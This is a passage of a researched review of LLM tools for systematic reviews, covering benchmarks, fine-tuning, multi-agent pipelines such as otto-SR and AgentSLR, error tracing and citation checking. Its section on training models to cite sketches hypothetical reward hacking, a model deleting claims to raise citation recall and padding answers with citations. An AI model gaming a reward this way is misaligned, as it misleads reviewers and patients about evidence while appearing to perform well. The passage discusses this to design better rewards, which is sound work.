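In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 multiple-choice questions, which can be scored without a judge. Each question compared an outcome under two treatments, and the possible answers were "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". One question compared a device that closes a hole in the heart with medication for preventing strokes, and the correct answer was "no difference".

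The models received the studies behind each conclusion, as full text for 114 of the 329 articles and as abstracts for the rest. The researchers kept a question only if studies with usable numbers made up at least 75% of the weight in the original analysis. The test therefore covers only the last stage of a review, after searching and screening have succeeded.

Of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of its answers correct (95% confidence interval 56.4% to 68.5%). Neither larger models nor reasoning models were consistently better, and models fine-tuned on medical knowledge did worse. Accuracy was higher when the individual studies agreed with the review's conclusion and when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. It tended to fall as the text grew longer. The models were also overconfident and, unlike the Cochrane reviewers, were not sceptical of low-quality findings.

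Medical training may have lowered scores partly for reasons unrelated to medicine. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it did not exactly match one of the five options, so a fine-tuned model that had become worse at following formats would lose points. If the studies did not fit into a model's context, the program fed them in pieces and had the model revise its answer with each piece, which could put models with short contexts at a disadvantage.

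In MedMeta, medical training brought a small, non-significant gain when the model had the abstracts, whereas Polzak and colleagues found a loss. The developers of these medical models used different data and methods, so both results can be right. Neither result gives a review team that can supply the studies a reason to prefer a medical model.

### Why retrieval helped in MedMeta

Retrieval improved the scores of all the models in *MedMeta*, but Kim and colleagues found that it made medical answers slightly less accurate. Much of the difference comes from the quality of the documents. In *MedMeta*, oracle retrieval supplied every relevant study, and the researchers had already removed meta-analyses whose conclusions did not seem to follow from the abstracts. Even the conditions that relied on search used a reranker and a collection in which 9% of the abstracts belonged to one of the 81 meta-analyses.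 Kim and colleagues searched much larger general sources without a reranker and often missed the evidence. Retrieval also helped in their study when the search found the evidence and the model cited it.

The questions also differed. Patients' questions and exam cases draw on established medical knowledge, much of which appears many times in a model's training data, while the conclusion of a particular meta-analysis depends on a few numbers that probably appear there rarely or never.

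Differences in scoring also widened the gap. Suppose a model sees only the title and writes "Drug X may reduce deaths in heart failure." Kim's experts would accept it if it were true. In *MedMeta*, it would lose points for omitting the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence, which the abstracts would have supplied. Part of the improvement in *MedMeta* is therefore a gain in detail rather than accuracy.

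*MedMeta* is closer to the final stage of an evidence review, after the team has chosen the studies. Kim and colleagues' results are a better guide to what happens when a program searches a large collection and writes an answer straight away.

### Training models to cite

Fine-tuning can teach a model to cite its evidence without teaching it new facts. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes using LoRA at rank 16 to train a model to label claims as true or false and give the numbers of the sentences that justify each label. The training examples come from FEVER, which has 185,445 claims checked against Wikipedia. The researchers then tested the model, without further training, on claims about science, climate and COVID-19. A reviewer can check a cited sentence in seconds, but may need much longer to check a reference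 to a whole paper.

This is supervised fine-tuning, because people had marked the right sentences in advance. OpenScholar's small model also learned to cite by imitating examples.

Reinforcement learning could reward citations directly. A program would split each answer into claims, check whether the cited passage supports each one, and use citation precision and recall as the reward. The model would then train on its own answers, including its mistakes. But a poorly chosen reward is easy to exploit. In the earlier example about drug X, three of the five claims had support. If the model deletes the other two, citation recall rises from 60% to 100%. This improves the answer if those claims were false, but one of them was that side effects were mild, and the answer now omits side effects altogether. Becker and colleagues saw the same trade-off when their model made fewer errors by stating fewer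 facts.

The reward would therefore also have to count how many of the important findings the answer covers, and it would need a reliable way to check that the sources support the answer's claims. Naboulsi's simple scoring model gave higher scores to answers with more citations, whether or not the cited works existed, and a model trained on such scores would learn to add more citations.

### Tasks that suit fine-tuning

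Retrieval is better than fine-tuning for facts that change or need a source. If investigators correct a trial's results, a team can replace one document in a collection, but it cannot easily find and change the same number in a model's weights.

Fine-tuning suits decisions that a team makes thousands of times under stable rules, when it has plenty of correct examples. Screening is a good candidate. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues fine-tuned a model with only 1.2 billion weights to screen studies, reasoning that a prompt alone may not give a model enough context. A living review may collect enough labelled records for fine-tuning over several updates. A new review usually has too few eligible studies to train on, and would need some of those for testing.

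Kim and colleagues trained a small Llama model for a similar task, filtering retrieved passages, and it kept far more of the relevant passages than GPT-4o did. A small fine-tuned model can also run on a team's own computers, which matters if the documents are confidential.

A model fine-tuned to extract data should learn the task without absorbing the trial results in its examples. An experiment by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that this can be done by updating only the attention layers, the parts of a model that relate the words of a text to one another, and freezing the rest. The model learned to answer in the right format, with 94.6% accuracy on the known facts in its training set. It learned only 1% of the new facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on old facts outside the training set. A team could train an extraction model this way and put each paper in the prompt, so that the numbers come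 from the paper. Kaplan and colleagues also trained only the attention layers on 15,000 examples of general instructions. The model again kept nearly all its old facts, but its answers won 47.2% of comparisons judged by a language model, against 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Neither test involved extracting data from research papers, so the team would first have to check the method on its own extraction tables.

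## Multi-agent pipelines for systematic reviews

Developers who divide a review among several model calls hope that narrower tasks will produce fewer errors and that one call will catch another's mistakes. How well this works depends on how they connect the calls.

### Four ways to connect the calls

In a fixed chain, one model call writes the search, the next screens the records and another extracts the data. Each call gets only the instructions and text for its own stage, so the model has less to mix up. Reviewers can also inspect the results between stages. But this chain has no step that looks for errors, so if the screening call rejects an eligible trial, the extraction call never receives it.

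Pipelines with duplicate reviewers imitate Cochrane's usual practice. Two model calls screen studies or extract data independently, and an adjudicator (a third call or a person) settles their disagreements. This catches errors that only one of the two calls makes, such as copying a number from the wrong row of a table. If both make the same mistake, they agree, so the adjudicator doesn't review it.

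Suppose each of two screeners misses 10 of 100 eligible studies, and the pipeline keeps any record that at least one of them accepts. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss a given study is 0.1 × 0.1, so the pipeline loses about one study. If eight of the ten studies each one misses are the same, it loses eight.

Two copies of one model are likely to resemble the second case. They have the same weights, so a vague criterion or an unusual table can mislead both in the same way. This would explain why a majority vote over 11 runs of GPT-4 raised sensitivity by only about 2 points in the ScreenPrompt study. Models from different developers may share fewer mistakes, although they learned from much of the same text. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) used models from two developers, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to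 extract 48 items from each of eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in children.

Keeping every record that any reviewer accepts also leaves more records to read. Sanghera and colleagues found 66 combinations of models, or of models and people, that kept every eligible record. The best precision among them was 45.8% on the development set but 14.5% on the full search results, where about six of every seven records kept were ineligible. With so many combinations, some probably reached 100% sensitivity partly by chance.

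In a writer-and-critic design, one model call produces a draft or a table, and another checks it against the sources and sends it back for correction. The critic should catch unsupported claims and misread numbers, but it can't detect a trial that the search missed, and it needs explicit instructions to look for gaps. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested four ways of extracting trial data, including self-checking and combining models. The three models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini, all had high precision but often omitted key information. A critic that checks only the entries in the table would miss most of those omissions.

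Deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations, often have a coordinator that splits the question into parts, sends each part to a researcher agent and combines their notes. This helps prevent omissions, because several agents can cover more sources than one prompt can hold. But each model call rewrites the information it passes on, and each rewrite can introduce errors.

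### TrialMind, a chain that people can edit

Wang and colleagues built TrialMind, a pipeline in which a language model proposes search terms for the treatment and the disease, then adds to them and refines them. A reviewer can edit the list before the program turns it into a Boolean query. These queries found 78.2% of the studies in published cancer reviews, compared with 7.3% for the baseline, GPT-4 alone. They were also much broader, returning 22,084 studies for immunotherapy compared with 27 for GPT-4 alone, so much of the work moved to screening.

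For screening, the model suggests eligibility criteria, which the reviewer can change, and then marks each criterion as met, not met or unclear for each record. The program adds up these judgements to rank the records. In a test with 2,000 candidates per review, the top 50 contained 65% to 71% of the eligible studies, depending on the type of treatment, and the top 100 contained more than 80%.

Adding up the judgements on each criterion can give an ineligible record the same score as one that may belong in the review. Suppose a met criterion counts as 1, a failed one as −1 and an unclear one as 0. A record that meets four criteria and fails one is ineligible, but it scores 3, the same as a record that meets three and leaves two unclear. TrialMind lets the reviewer choose another way of combining the judgements.

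Wang and colleagues tested search and screening separately, and their screening set included all the eligible studies, even any that the search had missed. If losses at the two stages are independent, a reviewer who reads the top 100 records would see about 62% of the eligible studies (0.78 × 0.80).

In a small pilot, the researchers also compared experts who used TrialMind with experts who worked alone. TrialMind improved recall by 71.4% and cut screening time by 44.2%. In data extraction, it improved accuracy by 23.5% and cut time by 63.4%. These percentages are probably relative, so a rise in recall from 42% to 72% would be a 71.4% improvement. TrialMind's developers ran the pilot themselves, but it tested whether people do better work with the tool than without it, which is what matters most to a review team.

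### otto-SR's four tests

otto-SR automates screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment. According to Cao, Arora and Cento (2025), in *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, it uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to convert PDFs into text, GPT-4.1 to screen and o3-mini-high to extract data. Christian Cao, who leads the project, also led the ScreenPrompt study. The team tested the pipeline in four phases, with these results in the current abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*:

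| Phase | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity |
| 2. Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy |
| 3. Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Agreement of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.74 on three assessment tools | No comparison |
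| 4. Reproducing and updating reviews | 146,276 records from 12 Cochrane reviews | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies in the original reviews |

The first phase used the original reviewers' decisions after full-text screening as the reference, so otto-SR would be marked wrong for keeping a study that those reviewers had wrongly excluded.

For extraction and risk of bias, the researchers created the reference standards through blinded adjudication, in which the judges do not know where an answer came from, rather than accepting the original reviews as correct. Some correction was necessary, because people make errors in about 15% of extracted items, most of them minor, according to research cited in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026). However, adjudication can favour the program if the judges see only the items on which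 it disagrees with the original review, because they can correct the reference in the program's favour but cannot find errors that the program and the original reviewers share.

The agreement scores for risk of bias use Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The highest score, 0.98, was for Cochrane's tool for randomised trials, and the lowest, 0.74, was for QUADAS-2, a tool for studies of diagnostic tests. AC2 can remain high when most studies receive the same rating, so a score of 0.98 does not prove that otto-SR can identify the few badly run trials.

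In the fourth phase, otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review (interquartile range 0 to 0.25), which implies that about nine of the 12 reviews lost none. Otto-SR also found nearly twice as many eligible studies as the original reviewers, though some of these may have appeared after the original searches. In the new meta-analyses, results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

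Before those meta-analyses, two reviewers examined every discrepancy, and the pooled estimates came from human-verified outputs. The fourth phase is therefore a good test of otto-SR as an assistant, but it does not show what the pooled estimates would have been without human correction. In a May 2026 conference abstract, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao claims "superhuman performance" without mentioning the human check. Cao reports that the pipeline reproduced and updated the 12 reviews in two days instead of about 12 work-years, but the two days probably do not include the human review.

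Outside researchers cannot easily repeat the tests, because, as UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* notes, the team had not released the tool publicly as of 2026.

### What these rates mean for a review

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are eligible. At the rates from the first phase, the result would be:

| | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies kept | 96.7 | 81.7 |
| Eligible studies missed | 3.3 | 18.3 |
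| Ineligible records kept | 9,900 × 0.021 = 207.9 | 9,900 × 0.019 = 188.1 |
| Precision | 96.7 / 304.6 = 31.7% | 81.7 / 269.8 = 30.3% |

otto-SR rejects 97.9% of ineligible records, but the 208 it misses would still make up about two-thirds of the records it keeps. A reviewer could remove them in a few days of reading. Each percentage-point change in specificity would add or remove 99 ineligible records.

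Losses also accumulate along the chain. If errors in screening and extraction are independent, the share of eligible studies for which otto-SR delivers a given value correctly is

0.967 × 0.931 ≈ 0.90

For people, the figure is 0.817 × 0.797, or 65%. Multiplying the rates assumes that screening and extraction errors are independent, but this assumption makes little difference for otto-SR. Its share would rise to 93.1% if it would have extracted data incorrectly from every study it misses in screening, and would be 89.8% if the two kinds of error never affect the same study.

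A meta-analysis of deaths needs four numbers from each trial: the deaths and the number of patients in both groups. If errors in these numbers are also independent, otto-SR gets all four right in 0.931⁴, or 75%, of the trials it keeps. About 73% of eligible trials (0.967 × 0.75) would then enter the meta-analysis with correct data. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to occur together in badly reported papers. Studies missed by the search can reduce the share even more. With a search like TrialMind's, which finds 78.2% of the studies, the share of eligible trials included with any given number correct would fall from 90% to 70%.

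### AgentSLR's lower scores

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*, which introduced AgentSLR, also shows where the losses occur. Its test contains 16,248 articles on seven pathogens, all with free full text, and the decisions of the epidemiologists who reviewed them. For four of the pathogens, it also includes the data these experts extracted.

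The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to compare three ways of choosing articles for full-text screening:

| First step | Sensitivity after full-text screening | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model screens abstracts | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| People screen abstracts | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| No abstract screening | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Most of the extra losses came from screening abstracts, which often leave out the numbers that make a paper eligible. Skipping abstract screening raised the running time from about 4 to 10 hours and the cost of converting PDFs from $37 to $303. Finding eight more eligible articles in every 100 is worth the extra time and money, although reviewers would also have more ineligible ones to remove.

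Extraction was harder. The model had to identify whether a paper contained a certain type of data, create the right number of records, and fill in each field. The researchers scored these tasks separately. If the experts recorded two outbreaks and the model recorded five, for example, the count score gives two correct records and three false ones, for a precision of 2/5, a recall of 2/2 and an F1 of 0.57. Across the three types of data, the five models averaged 0.72 to 0.80 for detecting the data and 0.61 to 0.67 for the content of the fields. For epidemiological parameters, such as the time between one infection and the next, no model reached 0.60. GPT-5.2 reached 0.84 on outbreaks, though only two pathogens had data for that test.

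Six epidemiologists also checked a sample of gpt-oss-120b's output against the articles. They judged 66% of its parameter records relevant, but only 40% of its transmission model records. When a record was relevant, 77% to 83% of its fields were accurate. One recurring error was recording results cited from earlier work as new findings, which would count the same patients twice in a meta-analysis.

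The claims in *AgentSLR* became more cautious between versions. The March 2026 abstract claimed "performance comparable to human researchers" and a reduction from about seven weeks to 20 hours. The later version warns that the tested models are not reliable enough for unsupervised use in epidemiology. Both versions give a 58-fold time saving, which compares 48.1 eight-hour working days with 0.83 of a 24-hour day of computing. Measured in hours, the saving is 19-fold. Neither figure includes time for people to correct the output. Another paper, covered in Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (3 December 2026), also predicts a large saving but requires human oversight.

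### Why the two pipelines' results differ

The tasks, scoring and reference standards explain AgentSLR's lower scores better than the models or the screening prompt do. AgentSLR tested newer models than otto-SR used, and its screening prompt was not completely different from otto-SR's, since it followed the ScreenPrompt method.

The reviews in the AgentSLR test cover many kinds of epidemiological data, and the model has to find every relevant estimate in a paper and match each one to the right population. Extracting a fixed list of data points from each study is easier, because the items to look for are specified in advance.

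AgentSLR's F1 is also lowered by both missing and invented content, whereas otto-SR's accuracy is the share of data points that are correct. Otto-SR's 93.1% and AgentSLR's 0.67 are therefore not directly comparable. The experts' ratings suggest that AgentSLR would have scored somewhat higher if its entries had been checked directly, although such a check cannot measure the data that the model missed.

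The otto-SR team adjudicated its reference standard for extraction, while AgentSLR used the epidemiologists' published annotations. If an annotator missed a number that the model found, it would probably count as an error in AgentSLR. The otto-SR team also tested people against its reference standard, and they scored only 79.7%. AgentSLR has no human score, so its results show that extraction needs correction but not that people would have done better.

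A review team will probably get results closer to otto-SR's when it needs a few clearly defined items from randomised trials, and closer to AgentSLR's when papers report many versions of the same quantity.

### Reconciling conflicting records

Extraction can produce several rows for one study, some of them contradictory. Joshi, Shethia and colleagues (2026), in *SLIDERS*, describe a pipeline that builds a table of evidence and then cleans it up:

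1. A model reads the question and information about the documents, and defines the columns of the table.
2. For each passage, it first decides whether the passage contains relevant evidence. Without this step, the model tended to invent values to fill the columns.
3. It extracts the values, and the program stores each one with the supporting text and the model's reason for choosing it.
4. Another agent groups rows that seem to describe the same thing, such as one treatment, population, outcome and time point. It decides whether the rows are duplicates, complement each other, conflict, or differ for a good reason.
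5. It writes database commands to merge or correct the rows. A verification agent compares the changes with what the first agent intended, and the program reverses any that do not match.

For example, one row may give a study's size as 147 and another as 189. The agent returns to the quoted text to check whether one number is wrong or the rows describe different groups of patients. This could help with the problem, described earlier, of three articles reporting on one trial.

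Joshi and colleagues tested most of the system outside medicine. On questions about 100 Wikipedia articles, SLIDERS scored 78.9 out of 100, or 60.5 without reconciliation. On questions about the financial filings of 100 companies, it scored 55.2, or 35.8 without reconciliation. Reconciliation added less than 3 points when the table was small enough to fit in one prompt, so it is most useful for large reviews.

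The agent chose the correct value only about 80% of the time when it was among the candidates. In the financial table, the agent recovered 90% of the correct rows, but only 49% of the rows it kept were correct, mainly because it did not recognise when different names referred to the same company. Drug names and trial abbreviations could cause the same problem.

### Does a pipeline beat a single model?

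Joshi and colleagues also compared several pipelines with GPT-4.1 on its own, on three sets of questions whose documents fit in one prompt.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| SLIDERS | 77.64 |
| GPT-4.1 alone, reading everything | 68.10 |
| DocETL, which extracts records from each part of a document | 62.45 |
| RLM, in which a model writes code and calls models on parts of the text | 61.38 |
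| Chain of Agents, which passes a running summary from one part to the next | 47.62 |

All four pipelines used GPT-4.1, and SLIDERS, RLM and Chain of Agents also used the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini for part of the work. Three of the four did worse than the single model. Repeated summarising may have lost details that GPT-4.1 could find in the full text, although the use of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini probably contributed too. Adding agents therefore does not guarantee better results, and a team should first test one capable model with a good prompt.

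On the questions that Polzak and colleagues drew from Cochrane reviews, the SLIDERS pipeline scored 71.5 and GPT-5, answering in one step, scored 66.2, even though SLIDERS used older models. This is the result closest to evidence synthesis.

Neither these comparisons nor TrialMind's comparison with GPT-4 gives the single model the same budget as the pipeline. A pipeline that makes 50 calls may do better simply because it processes more text or has more chances to correct itself. A fair test would give the single model an equal budget in tokens or money, for instance by having it answer several times and compare its answers. Without such a test, we cannot tell how much of a gain comes from dividing the work.

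However, spending more does not always improve results. In the AgentSLR test, GPT-5.2 cost about $1,348 per pathogen and averaged an F1 of 0.69 across all stages. Kimi K2.5 cost $277 and averaged 0.74, while gpt-oss-120b cost $14 and averaged 0.70.

### Finding the agent that made the error

If a long report contains an unsupported claim, developers need to know which call introduced it. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors in three open deep research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Their method compares each agent's output only with the input that agent received, and sorts errors into four types. Suppose a researcher's notes contain two cited findings, that drug X reduced deaths [12] and that it reduced hospital admissions [15], along with an uncited remark that side effects were mild. The coordinator could make these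 errors:

- **Hallucination:** It writes that drug X cured heart failure, which is not in the notes.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** It repeats that side effects were mild.
- **Uncited output:** It reports the fall in deaths without a citation.
- **Insufficient citations:** It reports the falls in deaths and admissions in one sentence but cites only [12].

The method traces an error back from the finished report. If the coordinator's sentence does not match the input the coordinator received, the method attributes the error to the coordinator. Otherwise, it repeats the test on the agent that supplied the information.

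Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to 20 research questions, with up to 10 sentences per agent for each question. The first four rows of the table show the share of an agent's sampled output that contained an error.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Summaries of search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
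| Extracts copied from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Errors in the final report traced to the coordinator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |

Agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest errors. AI-Q's search summaries, which combined all the documents from a search, had an error rate of 62.0%, compared with 0.9% for MS-Agent, which summarised each document separately. This supports processing each paper separately during data extraction.

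AI-Q's researcher made errors far more often than its coordinator, yet the tracing method attributed most errors in the final report to the coordinator. One reason is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. Another is that the method works backward from the report and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the coordinator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the coordinator. The 84.7% attributed to the coordinator is therefore not the share of errors that a perfect coordinator would prevent.

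About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. In TrajectoryKit, which used a small model throughout, 95% were hallucinations, typically an exact statistic that the cited source did not contain. Hirsch and colleagues think the model's strength affects the type of error more than the system's design does, but they did not test this by running the same system with different models.

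They then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. The first gave the coordinator extracts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. The second added an instruction to the coordinator not to use information without citations. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and 69.6% with the instruction, and precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and 91.0%, respectively. The standard errors for recall are 3 to 4 points, so the gain of about 5 points is uncertain, but both changes are easy enough to be worth trying.

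The verdicts come from GPT-5 mini, which matched people's verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences. The method also skips tables, which hold most of a systematic review's data. Developers of a review pipeline could apply the same idea to numbers by storing each agent's input and output, then finding the first step at which a number changed.

### Testing a pipeline on one review

Average results from other reviews are a poor guide to a new one, as the gap between otto-SR and AgentSLR shows. A team can test a pipeline itself by having people screen a set of records without seeing the pipeline's decisions. The team should freeze the prompts and model versions first, then run the pipeline once and count the eligible studies it misses.

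Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses among *n* eligible studies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a pipeline misses none of 60 eligible studies, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 4.9%. A single miss raises the limit to 7.7%. The five reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* had 20, 24, 32, 46 and 70 eligible studies. In the smallest review, finding all 20 would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 13.9%.

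Finding enough eligible studies also takes work. If 1% of the records are eligible, people have to screen about 6,000 to find 60. Checking only a sample of the rejected records reveals little when eligible studies are rare. In the example with 10,000 records, otto-SR would reject about 9,695. If 95 of these were eligible, reviewers who read 300 at random would still have a 5% chance of finding none of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five missed studies, they would have to read 45% of the rejected records.

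Screening is easier to test when the team is updating an existing review, because the team already knows which older studies are eligible. But the published review may have been in the model's training data, so the team should also test the model on new records. For extraction, two people can check a sample of papers and record whether each error would change the pooled estimate. The team should also run some studies through the whole pipeline, because testing each stage separately can miss errors that arise when data passes between stages.

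### Cochrane's study and the RAISE guidance

*Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes CESAR, a larger comparison that Cochrane is running. CESAR compares AI tools with the usual human process on abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. Its design comes from clinical trials that test several drugs against one control group. The researchers can drop a tool that performs badly or add a new one without restarting the study, which is useful because models often change before researchers publish their results.

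Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. Gerald Gartlehner described the evaluation plan in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, his slides for an April 2026 webinar in the National Academies' *Finding What Works in Health Care* (2026) series. The researchers planned to use 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews and to test both fully automated work and work that people check. They would also repeat the automated tasks ten times in one day to see how much the results vary, and trace how errors affect the meta-analyses. Gartlehner disclosed that RTI International, one of the two institutions he lists, has invested in Nested Knowledge, though he has no personal financial interest in it.

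The study drops a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For data extraction, the sensitivity limits are 90% and 98%, and a tool also fails if more than 3% of its entries contain major errors, meaning errors that could lead to a wrong conclusion. These rules remove clear failures but do not prove that the remaining tools are good enough. For example, a screening tool that finds 54 of 60 eligible studies would not be dropped, because its sensitivity is 90%, with a confidence interval of roughly 80% to 95.3%.

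In September, Cochrane (2026) said it expected findings later in the year, but none had appeared by early December. Reviewers need these findings. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 89% of 253 reviewers and other evidence specialists had used an automation tool, and the main barrier to further use was not knowing how well the tools worked.

Until the results appear, Cochrane refers its authors to RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), which released its fourth version in March 2026. Cochrane lets authors use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the rigour of the review. RAISE sorts uses into five categories:

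| Category | Condition |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | The team may use the output directly if it accounts for known limitations |
| Human verification required | People check the output before using it, usually in full |
| Validation within the review required | The team tests the tool on its own review and finds it adequate, for example comparable to people |
| Exploratory or supplementary | The output gives ideas or adds to established methods without replacing them |
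| Not acceptable | The limitations are too serious |

The category depends on the task as well as the tool. For example, RAISE accepts search agents such as Elicit and Undermind for a first look at the literature, but not for the formal search. Chatbots may help formulate a question or draft a protocol if people verify the result.

Validation within the review is realistic for a large or living review, but 20 eligible studies are too few to validate a pipeline convincingly. The team on a review that small could instead run the pipeline alongside two human screeners and read any record that the pipeline keeps but the screeners reject. The pipeline could then find studies the screeners missed, and its own misses would not remove any study from the review.

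## Checking citations after the text is written

Teams can check citations after a model has written the text, whatever method produced it. A program can usually check whether a source exists by searching databases, but a person or a model has to read the source to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that a displayed list of sources often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes doesn't show even that reliably.

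### Looking up a reference

Xu, Qiu and colleagues built an open-source program called CiteVerifier to check the references in their GhostCite test. It works in six steps:

1. A parser splits the reference into title, authors, year and venue.
2. The program looks for the title in a cache of references it has already checked.
3. If the title is not there, it searches DBLP, an index of computer science papers, and Google Scholar.
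4. If neither has the paper, it searches the web, which may turn up preprints, technical reports and very recent work.
5. If it still finds nothing, a language model parses the reference again, in case the first parser made a mistake, and the program repeats the searches.
6. The program compares the cited title with the titles it found, and accepts the reference if the best match has a similarity above 0.9.

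The similarity depends on how many single-character edits would turn one title into the other. A common formula is

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer title

Suppose a database contains the title "Drug X for heart failure in older adults: a randomised placebo-controlled trial", which has 79 characters. The table shows four references that a program might compare with it.

| Cited title | Edits | Similarity | Cited paper |
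|---|---|---|---|
| Spells "randomised" with a z | 1 | 0.99 | Real |
| Has "young adults" instead of "older adults" | 5 | 0.94 | Invented |
| Leaves out "placebo-controlled" | 19 | 0.76 | Real |
| Leaves out everything after "older adults" | 39 | 0.51 | Real |

With a threshold of 0.9, the program accepts the invented trial and rejects two references to the real one. A threshold of 0.95 would reject the invented trial but still reject those two, while a threshold of 0.5 would accept all four references. No threshold sorts them correctly, so a checker should also compare the authors, year and DOI.

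Xu, Qiu and colleagues justify the 0.9 threshold by comparing references from published papers with references written by models. Only 0.4% of the published references scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of the models' references. But almost all published references are real, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. They ran CiteVerifier on 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers on artificial intelligence and computer security. After they removed text-extraction errors, 2,530 flagged references remained. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these and found that 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 (29%) were invalid.

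Even some of the 739 flagged citations referred to real papers. In one, the citing authors had shortened a 150-character title to 42 characters, so its similarity to the full title could not exceed 0.28. A flag therefore doesn't prove that someone invented the paper, but it is a reason to look for it.

The researchers also checked 400 of the accepted references by hand and found no invalid ones. This puts the 95% upper limit on the share of invalid references at about 0.75%, or more than 16,000 in 2.2 million, which is over 20 times as many as the program found. The real number is probably much lower, but the sample is too small to confirm that.

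Asking a language model whether a reference exists is a poor substitute for a database search. Xu, Qiu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references from the published papers, half of them invalid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Only Baidu's ERNIE did better than chance, scoring 56% by rejecting 94 of the 100 references. The researchers switched on online search, but some models may not have used it, as in the main test.

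### Telling invented web addresses from dead ones

Models with web search often cite pages by URL. In April 2026, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined URLs that ten models and agents had cited in answers to 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 3.0% to 13.3% of the URLs showed no evidence of ever having existed.

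The researchers' program first requests each address. If the server returns an error or does not respond, the program labels the address non-resolving and looks for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and the address is dead. If not, the researchers count the address as hallucinated. For example, 10.1% of the addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent did not resolve, with 6.6% of all its addresses dead and 3.5% counted as hallucinated.

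Deep research agents invented 10.7% of the addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for search-augmented models, which answer after a simpler search. However, there were only two deep research agents, and Google's, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied 73% of their addresses. Google's agent invented 13.3% of the addresses it gave, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search-augmented models. The results are therefore clearer evidence of a difference between the two products than of a difference between the two types of system.

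The archive is incomplete, so if a real page goes offline before the archive saves it, the program counts its address as invented. This can inflate the rates, yet Rao and colleagues describe them as lower bounds, partly because they excluded addresses that returned a 403 error, which means that the site refused access. But when they opened 383 such addresses in a real browser, only 0.3% were dead, so the exclusion could hide few inventions. The rates could also be too low, because some websites return a working page for any address, including an invented one. The rates are therefore best read as approximations.

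Newer models seem to invent fewer web addresses. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026) compared the addresses that models cited with the search results they had received. All 6,790 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's cited addresses came from those results, as did 526 of GPT-5.3-chat's 534 and 4,364 of Grok-4.3's 4,406. A page in the search results may have gone offline, but the model did not invent its address. The share was lower on the ChatGPT platform, at about 95% of 168,510 cited addresses.

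### Models that check their own links

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, a small program that classifies a web address as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They gave it to three models as a tool, so the models could test their links and replace the bad ones before finishing an answer. The table shows the share of addresses that did not resolve in answers to 435 questions written by experts.

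| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
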